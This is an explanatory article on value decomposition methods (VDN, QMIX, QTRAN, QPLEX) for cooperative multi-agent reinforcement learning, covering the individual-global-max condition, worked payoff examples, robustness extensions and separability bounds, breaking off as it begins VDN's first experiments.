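# Value decomposition methods for team rewards: VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

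## One reward for the whole team: the learning problem

Value decomposition is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The methods train agents to act as a team when they all receive the same reward. For example, units in a video game win or lose a battle together, and a group of warehouse robots earns a point when an order leaves the building. A value decomposition method learns to estimate how good the team's combined action is, and it computes that estimate from one score per agent. After training, each agent uses only its own score and takes the action that ranks highest on it. VDN (value decomposition networks) started the current line of work in 2017, and the best-known methods since then are QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX. They differ mainly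 in how they combine the agents' scores, which determines the kinds of teamwork they can represent.

### The decision model

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it for $n$ agents. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which the agents may not see in full. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own finite set at the same time as the others, and together these form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The state and the joint action determine both the team reward $r = R(s, \mathbf{a})$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ of each possible next state $s'$. The reward is a single number shared by all agents, and it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Each agent then receives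 a private observation $o_i$, such as the part of the map within its range of sight.

One observation is often too little to act on, because an enemy that has just walked behind a wall is still there. So agent $i$ acts on its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations, and $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ stands for all the histories together. A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that takes agent $i$ from its history to an action. The team's aim is the set of policies with the highest expected discounted return,

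$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Private observations make this problem much harder than the single-agent version. Take two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can have seven observation histories (one empty, two of length one, four of length two), so by Amato's formula it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. Over five steps, the pair has $2^{62}$, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. In the worst case, the time needed to solve a finite Dec-POMDP exactly grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees the whole state can be solved in polynomial time. Practical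 methods therefore learn approximate solutions from experience.

### Learning action-values

Value decomposition builds on Q-learning, a method for one agent. Its central quantity is the action-value $Q(h, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent that had the correct action-values could simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning starts from arbitrary values and corrects them a little after every step. Once the agent has taken $a$, received $r$ and arrived at the longer history $h'$, the algorithm computes a target

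$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

and moves $Q(h, a)$ a small fraction of the way towards it. The gap $y - Q(h, a)$ is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best action-value at the next step is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then 5.5 and the error 1.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.15.

For a single agent that sees the full state, the estimates converge to the correct values under mild conditions, including that the agent keeps trying all its actions. The agent usually does this through epsilon-greedy exploration, in which it acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest current estimate.

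In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. A replay buffer and a target network keep training stable. The replay buffer stores past experience, and training draws random samples from it instead of using only the latest step. The target network is an older copy of the network, refreshed periodically. It supplies the values inside $y$, so the target does not shift with every update. Where the agent sees only part of the state, the network is usually recurrent, meaning it carries a running summary of the history from one step to the next.

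### Why one big learner fails

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward. Suppose one warehouse robot delivers a parcel while another drives in circles. The team receives one point, and both robots record that same point in their experience, so the reward alone doesn't show which robot earned it.

A designer could try to avoid working out each agent's contribution to the reward by treating the team as a single agent and scoring joint actions whole. Q-learning carries over directly, with the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ in place of $h$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in place of $a$. But the number of joint actions is the product of the agents' action counts. Ten agents with nine actions each have $9^{10}$ joint actions, about 3.5 billion, and the learner has to maximize over all of them to compute the target at every update and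 to choose the team's next action. If each agent could rank its own actions separately, the team would need only $10 \times 9 = 90$ scores.

Centralised control of large teams is possible with extra structure. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, ran all its units from one controller, which sampled the parts of each action in sequence. The Multi-Agent Transformer likewise picks one agent's action at a time, each conditional on the earlier picks. Amato explains that this reduces the number of options to consider from the product of the agents' action counts to their sum. However, agents late in the sequence need to know what the earlier ones chose. Any centralised policy also needs every agent's history as input, so robots without a reliable radio link cannot run it.

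A team reward can also stop one agent from learning. Suppose a two-player football team learns with goals as its team reward, and one player happens to become the better scorer early on. When the weaker player shoots, the result is on average worse than when it leaves the ball to its teammate. Training therefore lowers the value of the weaker player's shots, so that player stops shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve. Researchers call such a player a lazy agent. Its exploration interferes with a teammate that is already useful, so the learner settles on a policy in which one agent does the work and the other does little. The low value of the shots is accurate for the player's current skill, but it is a misleading guide to what the player could learn to do, and more data from the same lopsided play will not correct it.

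### Why separate learners fail

The opposite approach is independent Q-learning. Each agent runs Q-learning on its own history and actions, treats the team reward as its individual reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Each agent then compares nine values instead of 3.5 billion, and the agents can act without communicating.

This environment changes as the agent learns. When a teammate's policy changes, the same action after the same history leads to different results, so the value the agent is trying to estimate changes too. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats this as the key problem of independent Q-learning, since it removes the convergence guarantee that a single learner has. An agent can perhaps keep up with teammates that change slowly, but the replay buffer makes this harder by training it on experience from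 when they behaved differently. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the transition probabilities in the buffer as "not only non-stationary but also obsolete". Some early systems disabled the buffer because they performed better without it.

Independent learners also receive spurious rewards, which come from something a teammate did out of view. The robot that drives in circles gets a point for the other robot's delivery, and its update raises the value of driving in circles. If the teammate always behaved the same way, whatever the circling robot did, these rewards would raise the values of all the circling robot's actions equally and not change how they compare. But when the teammate is also learning, an action's value can rise just because the robot tried it while the teammate was performing well.

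Even a teammate that explores evenly can distort the picture. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied small games in which two agents choose once, receive a common payoff, and repeat. In one of them a certain kind of mismatch brings a penalty, set here to −100:

| | B plays $b_0$ | B plays $b_1$ | B plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
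| **A plays $a_0$** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **A plays $a_1$** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays $a_2$** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

The best outcomes are the two corners worth 10. Early in learning, however, B chooses more or less at random, so $a_0$ and $a_2$ each bring A an average of −30, while the middle action brings about 0.67. The same holds for B, so both agents come to prefer the middle action. Each agent's choice then makes the middle action best for the other, and they are almost certain to stay at a payoff of 2. With milder penalties, the agents reached a payoff of 10 more often.

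Claus and Boutilier tested whether agents do better with more information about each other. Their joint-action learners observe the teammate's actions and learn a value for every cell of the table, but they did little better than independent learners. Each agent still had to choose its own action, and it did so by averaging the cells, weighted by how often its teammate had played each action in the past. This gives nearly the same estimate as independent learning. In the penalty game, both agents could know that 10 was available and still keep collecting 2. Agents therefore need both an accurate joint value and a way to coordinate their separate choices based on it.

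Independent learning can still work. In a simpler game that paid 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated quickly. The paper also proves that, if exploration fades in the right way, both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium in repeated games of this kind (a joint action that no agent can improve on by changing only its own part), though not necessarily the best one. It is still an open question when independent Q-learning converges in problems with many states, and to what. One modification, hysteretic Q-learning, reduces the effect of teammates' exploratory mistakes by using a smaller learning rate when an outcome is worse than expected than when it is better. However, an agent cannot always tell whether a bad outcome came from a teammate's mistake or from chance.

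### Central training, separate action

Much of the difficulty comes from limiting agents during training to the information they will have when deployed. Teams usually train in a simulator, where an algorithm can read every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state as well. In centralised training with decentralised execution, training can use all agents' information, but each agent then acts only on its own history, so it still cannot respond to what only a teammate has seen. Amato traces the idea through planning methods for Dec-POMDPs back to work on team decisions in the 1950s, and notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

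Splitting a value into parts is also older than the current methods. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) structured the value function so that agents could find a jointly optimal action, within the limits of that structure, without listing every joint action. Their agents coordinated during execution as well as during learning. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars summed the action-values of several subagents, each with its own reward function, and had a central arbitrator choose the action. The methods that follow VDN use one team reward and no arbitrator.

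Value decomposition methods learn a utility $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each agent, which scores the agent's own actions given its own history. A mixing function combines the $n$ utilities into a joint action-value $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which estimates the team's expected return. The temporal-difference error compares $Q_{tot}$ with a target that contains the team reward, and the correction passes back through the mixing function to every utility at once. The procedure therefore needs no separate reward for each agent, and a utility need not be an expected return, because it is trained only through its contribution to $Q_{tot}$.

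During execution, the agents do not use the mixing function, and each takes the action with its highest utility. The team of ten therefore compares only 90 utilities, nine per agent. Together, the chosen actions form the greedy joint action. Training depends on this joint action too, because the target requires the maximum of $Q_{tot}$ over all 3.5 billion joint actions, and the greedy joint action is the only candidate for the maximizer that can be found with little computation. If another joint action has a higher $Q_{tot}$, the target is too low and the agents do not carry out the joint action that maximizes $Q_{tot}$.

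## The individual-global-max condition

Both problems disappear if the greedy joint action always has the highest joint action-value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, turned this requirement into a definition and named it individual-global-max, or IGM. In words, if every agent takes the action with its own highest utility, the team ends up with the joint action that has the highest joint action-value. In symbols, the utilities $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ satisfy IGM for a joint action-value $Q$ at the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ if

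$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for the action, or actions, at which a function reaches its maximum.

The definition applies to one joint history at a time. Son and colleagues call a task factorizable if, at every joint history, there are utilities that satisfy IGM for its joint action-value. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, adds that IGM should ideally hold at every joint history, or at least at those the agents' policies reach.

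VDN, QMIX and QPLEX each use a mixing function that makes $Q_{tot}$ and its utilities satisfy IGM whatever values training produces. But there may be no utilities that satisfy IGM for the task's correct joint action-value. In that case the agents still maximize $Q_{tot}$, although it differs from the correct joint action-value.

### What the condition buys

The first benefit is that the agents can choose separately without giving up any joint action-value.

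The second benefit is a cheap learning target. Under IGM, the maximum over joint actions is the value of the greedy joint action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}'), \qquad \bar{a}'_i = \arg\max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i)$$

The algorithm evaluates the mixing function only once, at the greedy joint action. Adding an eleventh agent to the team of ten adds nine utilities to compare but multiplies the number of joint actions by nine. The computation needed to find the maximum therefore grows linearly with the number of agents instead of exponentially.

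IGM achieves this while constraining very little. It fixes which joint action is best and leaves all the other values free. Take two agents, A and B, with these joint action-values:

| | B plays $b_0$ | B plays $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays $a_0$** | 10 | −50 |
| **A plays $a_1$** | 3 | 9 |

If $a_0$ and $b_0$ have a utility of 1 and the other two actions have a utility of 0, IGM holds because the greedy joint action is the cell worth 10. It would still hold with the same utilities if the −50 were −5,000 or the 9 were 9.99. Son and colleagues point out that multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't affect IGM. IGM also doesn't constrain how an agent ranks its second-best and third-best actions.

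### Three nested classes

Son and colleagues give two properties that are each sufficient for IGM. One is additivity, the form VDN uses, in which $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i$. The other is monotonicity, the form QMIX uses, in which

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

so that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one utility rises and the others stay fixed.

Every additive value is monotonic, since the derivative of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1. Every monotonic value satisfies IGM, because switching the agents one at a time to their highest-utility actions never lowers $Q_{tot}$, so no joint action can beat the greedy one. Hence

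$$\text{additive} \subset \text{monotonic} \subset \text{IGM}$$

Both inclusions are strict. Suppose two agents must push a heavy door together, and the team earns 1 if both push and 0 otherwise. A monotonic mixing function can represent this reward by returning the smaller of the two agents' utilities, where pushing has utility 1 and waiting has utility 0. No sum of utilities can represent it, because the diagonal cells of the reward table total 1 and the off-diagonal cells total 0. In a table of sums, these totals must be equal, since each pair of cells contains all four utilities once.

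The table with the −50 satisfies IGM but is not monotonic. When B plays $b_0$, $a_0$ is better than $a_1$ (10 against 3), but when B plays $b_1$, $a_1$ is better (9 against −50). If the table were monotonic, A's higher-utility action would be at least as good in both columns, or the two rows would be identical if A's utilities were equal, and neither is true here.

### Ties and the XOR game

When several actions share the maximum, the definition has two readings. On the equality reading, the combinations of individually best actions must be exactly the set of best joint actions. On the subset reading, every such combination must be a best joint action, but there may be other best joint actions as well:

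$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \arg\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i) \subseteq \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

The product on the left is the set of all joint actions in which each agent takes one of its best actions. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the condition this way in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and explain in a footnote that $Q_{tot}$ may have more maxima than the utilities do.

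The subset reading is enough for both benefits, because however each agent breaks its own ties, the team takes an optimal joint action and the target contains the true maximum. All monotonic values are also IGM values under the subset reading, but not under the equality reading. Suppose the team earns 1 if at least one of two agents presses a buzzer. This value is monotonic (the mixing function returns the larger utility), and three of the four joint actions are optimal. Combining each agent's set of best actions gives one, two or four joint actions, never three, so this value fails the equality reading.

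The choice of reading decides what one should conclude from the XOR game, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents choose between actions 1 and 2 and earn 1 if their choices differ:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **A plays 2** | 1 | 0 |

The best joint actions are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The product of the agents' individually best actions contains both only if each agent's two actions are tied for best. But the product then also contains (1, 1) and (2, 2), which give no reward, so equality fails for any utilities. The subset reading holds if A prefers action 1 and B prefers action 2, since the greedy joint action is then (1, 2).

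*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the equality reading and proves that no value decomposition based on IGM can represent this game. If A's utility is higher for action 1, every optimal joint action must have A playing 1, so (2, 1) must be worth less than 1, which is false. If each agent's two actions have equal utility, all four cells must have the same value, which is also false. Fu and colleagues also fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the four payoffs with equal weight on each cell, and none reached zero error over six random seeds.

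Fu and colleagues contrast this with policy-gradient methods, which skip the utilities and adjust each agent's action probabilities directly towards a higher expected return. With a separate policy for each agent, such a method provably reaches one of the two optimal joint actions. It cannot do so with one shared policy, because if both agents play action 1 with probability $\alpha$, their choices differ with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 0.5. They conclude that policy gradients can be preferable in tasks with several equally good ways to coordinate, and that value decomposition "fundamentally" fails to converge in this task.

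The second conclusion is too strong. VDN and QMIX cannot represent the table exactly under either reading, because it is neither additive nor monotonic. But the theorem does not cover the subset reading, and QPLEX's formula can approximate the payoffs arbitrarily closely by making (1, 2) greedy and giving (2, 1) a value just below 1, so QPLEX's remaining error more likely comes from training.

A representation error also does not always lead to a bad choice. With equal weight on the four cells, the best-fitting sum is 0.5 everywhere, so the utilities are tied and agents that break ties at random earn 0.5 on average. If the team instead already plays (1, 2) nearly all the time, and the remaining data is split equally among the other three cells, the best-fitting sum is about 1 for (1, 2), about 2/3 for each of the two matching cells, and about 1/3 for (2, 1). The value for (2, 1) is badly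 wrong, but the greedy joint action is (1, 2) and the team keeps earning 1.

### When one agent knows more than another

Differences in what the agents have seen cause a failure that no reading of the definition removes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and only agent 2 sees how it lands. Agent 1 must call heads or tails, and the team earns 1 if the call is right. Agent 2's action has no effect. The correct joint action-values are:

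| | Agent 1 calls heads | Agent 1 calls tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 saw heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 saw tails** | 0 | 1 |

The rows are different joint histories, but agent 1's own history is the same in both, so its utilities must be the same too. IGM requires $Q_1$ to be strictly higher for heads in the first row and strictly higher for tails in the second. No utility that depends only on agent 1's own history can meet both requirements, and a more flexible mixing function doesn't help. In Son and colleagues' terms, the task is not factorizable.

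However, the team loses no achievable return here. A central controller that reads both histories could obtain the values of 1 in the table, but agents that cannot communicate are right half the time whatever agent 1 calls. A sum of utilities fitted to equal numbers of all four cases gives 0.5 throughout, which is the team's expected return. If agent 2 could first move somewhere that agent 1 can see, its movement could signal the result. Agent 1's history would then differ between the two cases, and suitable utilities could exist when it makes the call.

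### Mixing with the true state

Suppose that neither agent sees the coin. There is only one joint history, each call is worth 0.5, and IGM holds with tied utilities. But the simulator's state still includes how the coin landed, and most implementations use this kind of information. In QMIX, for example, the mixing network receives the true state $s$ during training, so its output is $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$, although the original theory omits the state.

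Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what IGM should mean for such a value. The agents don't know the state, so the value that matters is the average over the states that are possible given the joint history:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big] = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

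They call this History-State IGM. QMIX enforces a stronger condition, in which the greedy joint action maximizes $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ in every state. Its utilities depend only on the agents' histories, so the state can change the value of $Q_{tot}$ but not which joint action maximizes it. This holds even though the best action in a known state is often not the best action for agents that cannot see the state. A joint action that is best in every state is also best on any average over states, so History-State IGM follows. Marchesini and colleagues prove the same for QPLEX.

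These proofs concern only which action ranks highest, and Marchesini and colleagues say that other biases may remain. One such bias appears in the hidden coin example. Suppose agent 1 tries both calls equally often and its utility is slightly higher for heads. When the coin shows heads, a monotonic mixing function that receives the state can fit the correct values exactly, 1 for calling heads and 0 for calling tails. When the coin shows tails, the correct values are reversed, but the mixing function cannot rank tails above heads, so its best fit is 0.5 for both. On average, calling heads then has a $Q_{tot}$ of 0.75, although it really earns 0.5. If the coin came at the end of a longer task, this excess would enter the targets of earlier steps. The excess shrinks as agent 1 explores less, because most of the data then come from calling heads, and the estimate for that call moves to its real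 average.

Marchesini and colleagues could not extend their proof to Weighted QMIX, a variant of QMIX that gives some errors more weight than others. The existing theory for Weighted QMIX assumes that every agent sees the full state. They also show that the usual implementation of QPLEX loses the method's main theoretical advantage. In theory, QPLEX can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, because its mixing weights depend on the joint history. In the code, the weights depend on the state instead, so different joint histories that lead to the same state get the same weights.

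It isn't clear how much the state contributes in practice. Marchesini and colleagues replaced it with random numbers or with a vector of zeros and tested the methods on SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. On one battle, with the settings tuned for each kind of input, the average returns out of a maximum of 20 were:

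| Input to the mixing network | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| Random numbers | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Zeros | 14.7 | 18.3 |

QMIX did about one point worse without the state and QPLEX about two points better, though QPLEX's results with the state varied a lot between runs. Before the extra tuning, random numbers had hurt QMIX considerably. Results from a single battle can't show that the state is useless in general, but they are evidence against the common assumption that these methods work because of the state.

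### Is the condition lossy?

Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the true state and call IGM a lossy decomposition. They define a local observation as insufficient if the state can change while the observation stays the same. If two such states have the same local histories, the agents' utilities are also the same in both. A lossless decomposition would then require both states to have the same best joint action, but in many tasks the best joint actions differ.

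The private coin is an example of this, and so is the coin that nobody sees, even though IGM holds on joint histories in that case. Hong and colleagues therefore measure the loss against agents that know the whole state. Part of that loss comes from acting on less information, and no training method can recover that part.

Their second claim is about training. Each target contains the estimate for the next step, so an error made there returns, discounted, in the estimate for the current step. If the decomposition adds an error at every step $k$ from the current step $t$ to the end of the episode at $T$, the errors add up to

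$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\,\big[\text{error}_{\text{dec}}(k) + \text{error}_{\text{other}}(k)\big]$$

where $\text{error}_{\text{dec}}$ comes from the decomposition and $\text{error}_{\text{other}}$ from everything else, such as noise and the limits of the network.

The remedy, IGM-DA, trains two teams of agents. The first, a team of experts, learns by value decomposition with utilities computed from the global state, so missing information causes no error in the targets. The second learns to imitate the experts from local observations alone, using DAgger, an imitation method in which the learners gather the experience and the experts supply the actions to copy. The decomposition error then occurs only once, at the imitation stage.

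Hong and colleagues tested this on six SMAC battles with the agents' sight range cut to zero, so each unit had access only to its own attributes and available actions. The average win rate rose from 47.8% to 68.9% for QMIX and from 41.0% to 63.1% for QPLEX. On the 3s_vs_5z battle, QMIX went from 1.9% to 43.9%. The gains were smaller with a longer sight range, as expected if the missing information was the cause.

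Copying an expert that knows more can also lead an agent to choose worse actions. Suppose the hidden-coin game has a third option, "pass", which always earns 0.8. The expert sees the coin, calls it correctly and never passes. In Hong and colleagues' formula, the imitator's value for an action is the share of cases in which the expert chose it, so heads and tails each get 0.5 and passing gets 0. The imitator therefore guesses and earns 0.5 on average. Utilities trained directly on the rewards would be about 0.5 for heads, 0.5 for tails and 0.8 for passing, so the agent would pass. IGM-DA therefore suits tasks in which the experts' actions remain sensible for agents that see less, which seems to be true of the SMAC battles.

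### A robust version

All of this assumes that the agents will act in the environment they trained in. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, extend IGM to the case where the real environment may differ from the simulator. They start from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of models of how the environment responds to the agents' actions, grouped around the training model. The robust joint action-value of a joint action is its value under the worst model in the set:

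$$Q^{\mathcal{P}}_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} Q^{P}_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

Distributionally robust IGM, or DrIGM, requires the agents' greedy actions on their robust utilities to maximize this worst-case value. The definition uses the subset reading, and it reduces to ordinary IGM if the set contains only one model.

The obvious way to get robust utilities is to let each agent assume its own worst case, but this can fail. Suppose agent 1 has two actions, agent 2 has only one, the joint value is the sum of the utilities, and there are two possible models, X and Y:

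| | Agent 1's utilities | Agent 2's utility | Joint values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 4 and 2 | 0 | 4 and 2 |
| **Model Y** | 0 and 1 | 10 | 10 and 11 |

Model X is worse for the team whichever action agent 1 takes, so the robust joint values are 4 for the first action and 2 for the second, and the first is best. But agent 1's own worst-case utilities for these actions are 0 and 1, both under model Y, so it picks the second.

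Qu and colleagues solve this by making all agents use the same worst case. They find the joint action with the highest robust value, then the model that is worst for the team at that joint action, and take every agent's utilities from that model. In the example, this is model X, and agent 1 correctly picks its first action. They prove that the construction satisfies DrIGM whenever suitable utilities exist for every model in the set, and that it works with the conditions behind VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. The proofs also assume that the agents' observations, taken together, reveal the full state.

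If the real environment is one of the models in the set, the robust value of every joint action is a guaranteed lower bound on its true joint action-value. This follows almost directly from taking the worst case over the set. The guarantee does not cover changes that the designer left out of the set, and it applies to the exact robust values, which a trained network only approximates.

In training, the robust versions change the target. One kind of uncertainty set allows an arbitrary change to the environment's response with weight $\rho$, and the target becomes

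$$y = r + \gamma(1 - \rho)\, Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

This has the same form as an ordinary target with a smaller discount factor, which is 0.891 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$. For this kind of set, robustness therefore amounts to giving less weight to later rewards.

Qu and colleagues tested their methods on SMAC and on a simulated heating and air-conditioning task from SustainGym, a suite of energy simulators. They report that under conditions that differed from training, the robust versions consistently did better than the ordinary ones and also beat a recent robust method for cooperative agents. Both tests were simulated, so it is still unknown how well the gains carry over to a real building.

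## The sum of utilities: VDN

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced VDN, which computes the team's value as the sum of the agents' utilities. This mixing function doesn't use the true state and has no parameters to learn, so all of VDN's learned parameters are in the agents' own networks.

### One training step

In the original version, each agent's network passes the current observation through a layer of 32 units and then an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer. The last layer computes one number for how good the situation is and, for each action, another for how much that action adds to or subtracts from it. An action's utility is the sum of these two numbers.

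Suppose two agents receive a team reward of 1 in a training step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Their networks output utilities of 2 and 3 for the actions they took, so $Q_{tot}$ is 5. For the next step, the target networks' highest utilities are 3.5 and 2.5. Because a sum satisfies IGM, adding these gives the maximum of $Q_{tot}$ over all joint actions, which is 6. The target is therefore $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, and the error is 1.4.

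Raising either utility raises $Q_{tot}$ by the same amount, so backpropagation through the sum passes the full error of 1.4 to both utilities. If the utilities were entries in a table and the learning rate were 0.1, they would rise to 2.14 and 3.14. In a neural network, the error propagates from each utility into the weights of that agent's network, and through the LSTM to earlier steps. Sunehag and colleagues trained on stretches of eight steps and used targets that combined rewards from several steps ahead, so that a reward affects the value estimates of earlier actions sooner.

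With independent Q-learning, the first agent would instead compare its 2 with a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 3.5 = 4.15$, and the second would compare its 3 with $1 + 0.9 \times 2.5 = 3.25$. Each agent would fit its own utility to a target that includes the whole team reward, whereas VDN fits only the sum of the two utilities to such a target.

This difference helps with spurious rewards, even though every agent receives the same error. In the earlier example, one robot delivers a parcel while its teammate drives in circles. Once the delivering robot's network can predict the delivery, $Q_{tot}$ already includes the expected point. The error is then close to zero when the point arrives, so the value of driving in circles hardly changes. Early in training, the circling robot gets some undeserved credit, but it also drives in circles when no delivery follows, and the resulting negative errors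 remove that credit. The delivering robot's network can tell the two situations apart because the robot can observe its own parcel.

### When a sum is exact

Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with rewards that separate by agent. Suppose that with two agents

$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = r_1(o_1, a_1) + r_2(o_2, a_2)$$

although the agents only ever receive the total. For any fixed policies, the team's expected return is then the expected return from $r_1$ plus the expected return from $r_2$, since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

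Each part can still depend on the whole state and on both agents' actions, so this is not yet VDN's form. If two robots deliver parcels in separate halls, robot 1's future deliveries depend only on its own actions, and the sum can be exact. If they share a narrow aisle, robot 1's future deliveries also depend on whether robot 2 is in the way, and VDN has to approximate them from robot 1's own history. Sunehag and colleagues expect the approximation to be good when an agent's own observations and actions largely determine its own rewards, with its memory or messages from teammates supplying some of the missing information.

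Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out exactly how much the agents may affect each other before a sum stops being exact. In their main model, each agent has its own state and its own reward, which depends only on that state and the agent's action. The team follows a fixed policy. A matrix $P_{AB}$ contains the probability of every next combination of states and actions for agents A and B, given the current combination. The agents are separable if

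$$P_{AB} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j = 1$$

Each term describes two agents that move independently, and $\otimes$ multiplies their transition probabilities. If no such decomposition exists, the agents are entangled. Chen and Peng took the name from quantum physics, where the definition is almost the same, except that the weights $x_j$ cannot be negative.

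If the agents are separable, the joint action-value of the policy is exactly the sum of one value per agent. Conversely, if the discount factor is above zero and the values add up exactly for every choice of the agents' rewards, with each agent's value computed from its own reward, then the agents must be separable.

Separable agents can still constrain each other. Separability requires that each agent's next state and action, considered alone, depend only on that agent's current state and action. In Chen and Peng's example, a ride-hailing platform gives each order to one of two drivers at random. The drivers' actions are perfectly correlated because exactly one of them gets the order, but the drivers are still separable because each has a one-half chance of getting it wherever the other is. A platform that sends the nearest driver would violate the condition, since one driver's chance of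 an order would then depend on the other's location.

Most real teams are entangled to some degree, so Chen and Peng also bound the error. Let $E_A$ measure how far agent A is from following a model that depends only on its own state and action. More precisely, it is the largest error in probability that the best such model makes about A's next step, over all current situations and all events. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the largest rewards in absolute size that the two agents can receive, then in every situation

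$$\big|Q_{AB} - (Q_A + Q_B)\big| \leq \frac{4\gamma\,(E_A R_A + E_B R_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The error is zero without entanglement and grows at most in proportion to it. But the bound is very loose when later rewards carry a lot of weight. With rewards of at most 1, $E_A = E_B = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 7.2, while the joint value can be at most 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is uninformative because it rises to 792, while the joint value can be at most 200.

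Chen and Peng have a more encouraging result for large teams of $N$ identical agents of which only a fixed number can be active at a time, such as patients in a health programme that can call only some of them each day. An index policy activates the agents whose states have the highest priority. Under two technical conditions, which rule out erratic behaviour as the team grows, each agent's entanglement shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With many agents, the share of agents in each state hardly changes, so an agent's own state almost determines whether it will be active. The total error, averaged over the situations the team encounters, then grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$. If the team's total value grows in proportion to $N$, a team 100 times as large has about a tenth of the relative error. In simulations with up to 1,800 agents, the measured error followed this pattern.

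These results apply to VDN only indirectly. Chen and Peng study how well a sum evaluates a fixed policy, not whether learning finds a good policy. They fit each agent's value to that agent's own rewards, which can't be observed separately under a team reward. VDN instead fits all the utilities jointly to the total, which they don't analyze. Joint fitting can sometimes do better, as in their example of entangled agents whose joint value is still an exact sum, provided that each part may depend on both agents' rewards. So when rewards separate by agent, low entanglement means a good sum exists for VDN to find, but high entanglement doesn't prove VDN will fail.

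### The first experiments

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on three two-player games in small grid worlds. Each player has eight actions and sees only a five-by-five window of squares, mostly in front of it.

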